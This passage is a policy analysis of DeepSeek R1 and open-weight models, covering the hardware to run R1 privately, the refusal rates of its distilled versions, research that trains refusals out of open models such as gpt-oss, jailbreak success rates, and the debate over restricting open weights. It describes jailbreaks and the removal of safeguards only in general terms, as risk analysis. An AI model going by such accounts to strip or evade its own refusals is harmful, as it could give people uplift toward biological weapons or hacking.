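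Running the full R1 privately removes the filter and the logs of each request, but it takes serious hardware. An Nvidia H200, a chip made for data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so five could just hold the 671 gigabytes of weights:

5 × 141 = 705 gigabytes

That leaves little room for the model's working memory. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would halve the space to about 336 gigabytes, with some loss of accuracy, but the model would still be too large for ordinary laptops. Users don't have to buy the chips, because cloud companies rent them by the hour. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud-based H200s and newer chips. A company, a university or an organised criminal group could run the full R1, but the cost and set-up were real obstacles for a lone beginner.

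The distilled versions could run on ordinary computers but were weaker. Smaller models tend to know fewer facts, which matters for questions about biology or chemistry. The distilled versions also differed in how readily they complied. In a Chinese-language test at China Unicom, Zhang and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter version was generally the best at refusing, the 70-billion one was the worst, and the smallest gave the most harmful replies. A person who downloaded "R1" to a laptop therefore might not get the ability or the willingness to comply that testers had found in the full model.

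NIST reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The figure covers all of DeepSeek's models and doesn't show how many people ran the full R1, or how many of them did so after a hosted model refused their requests.

R1 thus met the third condition best for people with some money and technical skill. People with neither could use it through a hosting service, but gave up the privacy that makes open weights attractive to someone planning a crime.

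### Removing the refusals

Developers and hobbyists can train the refusals out of any open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues cut gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero while preserving its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. They also noted that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, including distilled versions of R1. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) similarly argues that even if developers train a model not to hack, anyone can download it and "retrain the AI to hack all day long".

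For someone prepared to use a modified copy, R1's original refusal rate therefore mattered less than its capability. In the illustration from Anthropic's figures, removing R1-0528's few remaining refusals would raise its combined figure from 18 to 22. Removing refusals from an open-weight model with Sonnet 4's score would raise its combined figure from 40 to 80. A capable model that often refuses could become more dangerous after modification than a weak model that always complied.

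In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss resisted common jailbreaks far better than R1-0528 but was also better at hacking, so a copy modified to remove its refusals would probably have been more useful for hacking than R1-0528.

R1's original refusal rate still matters for people who use the model through a host or run the official weights unmodified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. But lack of skill is less of a barrier than it might seem, because once one person has removed the safeguards, others can download the modified model.

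Removing refusals does not give a model knowledge or skills it lacks. The specially trained gpt-oss models were still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The original gpt-oss had never refused the team's hacking exercises, so removing refusals could not improve its performance on them, and it still performed worse than o3 even after extra training on hacking.

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data might be harder to undo, but OpenAI's attempt had little measurable effect. The company filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology.

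### What was already available

Before R1's release in January 2025, someone who could run an automated jailbreak search could already get a capable model to answer nearly any request. Cisco's jailbreaks worked on nearly every request with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released six months before R1, and on most requests with GPT-4o, a hosted model. GPT-4o was also far easier to use than a self-hosted R1, though OpenAI could detect misuse and close the user's account.

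R1 made it easier to get answers to hazardous requests. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, it answered far more plain requests about weapons and drugs than DeepSeek-V3, released a month earlier. It was also much worse than Llama 3.1 405B at resisting Scale AI's prewritten jailbreaks about weapons. R1 made more difference to people who asked plainly or copied a single prompt than Cisco's scores suggest. People who used modified models would have gained less, because others had already published models that would not refuse.

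R1 was more novel for its capability than for its compliance with hazardous requests. The Center for AI Safety reported that R1 scored 9.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the highest score of any publicly available model at the time. OpenAI's hosted o3-mini scored 13% when it came out 11 days later. R1 kept its lead among open-weight models for longer, but by August 2025 two open-weight rivals did about as well as R1-0528 on some biology tests in a comparison by Wallace and colleagues.

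Whether the fourth condition holds therefore depends on what a user wanted. R1 was new in combining open weights, strong reasoning and weak refusals, but users could already get harmful answers from other models.

### Do refusals on hosted models still matter?

The benefit of a hosted model's refusals depends on the next-best option they leave to a malicious user. If U is the uplift that a person gets from a model, then

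benefit = U(hosted model without refusals) − the larger of U(hosted model with refusals) and U(best open-weight model)

The benefit of refusals disappears if people can easily get round them or get the same help from an open-weight model. Nobody has published an uplift trial for R1, so only a rough illustration is possible. If we treat Anthropic's pathogen scores as a measure of uplift and assume Sonnet 4 refuses every dangerous request, its refusals would deprive a malicious user of 80 points of help if no open-weight models existed, 58 if R1-0528 were available, and none if an equally capable open-weight model were available.

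*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum essay, comes close to the view that open weights have made refusals by hosted models pointless. It argues that forecasts that omit open models also overlook the lack of any plan to defend against those models' most serious risks. This is a fair criticism of safety plans that cover only hosted models. But showing that R1 made refusals pointless would require evidence that people who were refused elsewhere switched to R1 and got about as much help. The biology results suggest otherwise, and downloads and compliance rates can't provide that evidence.

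The opposite view is that refusals protect hosted models' lead. Amodei's February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk supports part of this view. He argued that a model's power matters most and said that "open weights models are fine up to some certain scale". He thought the United States could hope for a lead of at most two years, and suggested spending perhaps six months of it on making models safe. Such a lead would also give defenders time to prepare before similar abilities became freely available.

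But a lead in capability protects people only if hosted models refuse dangerous requests. Supporters of this view would have to show that they do, and the evidence is mixed. Claude answered about half of Anthropic's expert-level weapons questions. Supporters would also have to show that the lead exists in the relevant skills, since R1 did better than Claude on the hardest weapons questions.

A third group accepts that R1 itself did little harm but expects the answer to change as open-weight models catch up. Amodei made an early version of this argument when he warned about future models in the same interview. Three months later, Steven Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, developed it in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025). He wrote that R1 matching o1 posed little specific risk, because R1 had reproduced general reasoning skills. He was more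 worried about Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic could not rule out that it would significantly help people with basic training make biological weapons. If DeepSeek released an equally capable model, anyone could download it, nobody could enforce limits on its use, and American law would not reach its developer.

Adler also acknowledged that this fear could be mistaken, since Anthropic might have overestimated Opus 4, few people want to carry out such an attack, and getting the materials might be harder than gaining the knowledge. He thought it unwise to rely on any of these. The position still needs evidence that a model at Opus 4's level provides uplift outside a written test, and that an open-weight model has reached that level in biology.

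Open-weight models have since matched or nearly matched Opus 4 in general ability. NIST found DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which came out three months after Opus 4. But CAISI's biology test for GLM-5.2 did not check accuracy, and Concordia AI found only that V4 Pro might help with tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting, so neither result shows whether Adler's "DeepSeek for bioweapons" exists yet.

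By July 2026, the debate had moved to whether governments should restrict open-weight models at all. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Kimi K3's near-frontier performance had set off this debate, and that the Trump administration was considering action against open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open models.

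Amodei did not sign, but in a post published by Anthropic he denied ever supporting a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. For more capable models, he was more concerned about openness than he had been in 2025, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and developers can't withdraw released weights. He argued that banning American businesses from using these models would not help, since those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

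The letter's signatories asserted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the reverse was at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might weaponise a virus quickly while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy. Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Axios noted that Amodei acknowledged a ban would shield companies like Anthropic from competition. His claim was also more modest than those that either side's critics usually attack, because he left the risk of open models to be settled by testing.

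Written tests may not settle the question. Epoch AI points out that they don't measure hands-on laboratory skill or the difficulty of getting equipment without being noticed, and that laboratory trials with human participants would be better evidence. Even these trials could overestimate the danger if they supply a working laboratory, which real attackers would have to obtain themselves. They could also underestimate it if they last only a few weeks, because participants would have less time and less reason to persist than a determined group.
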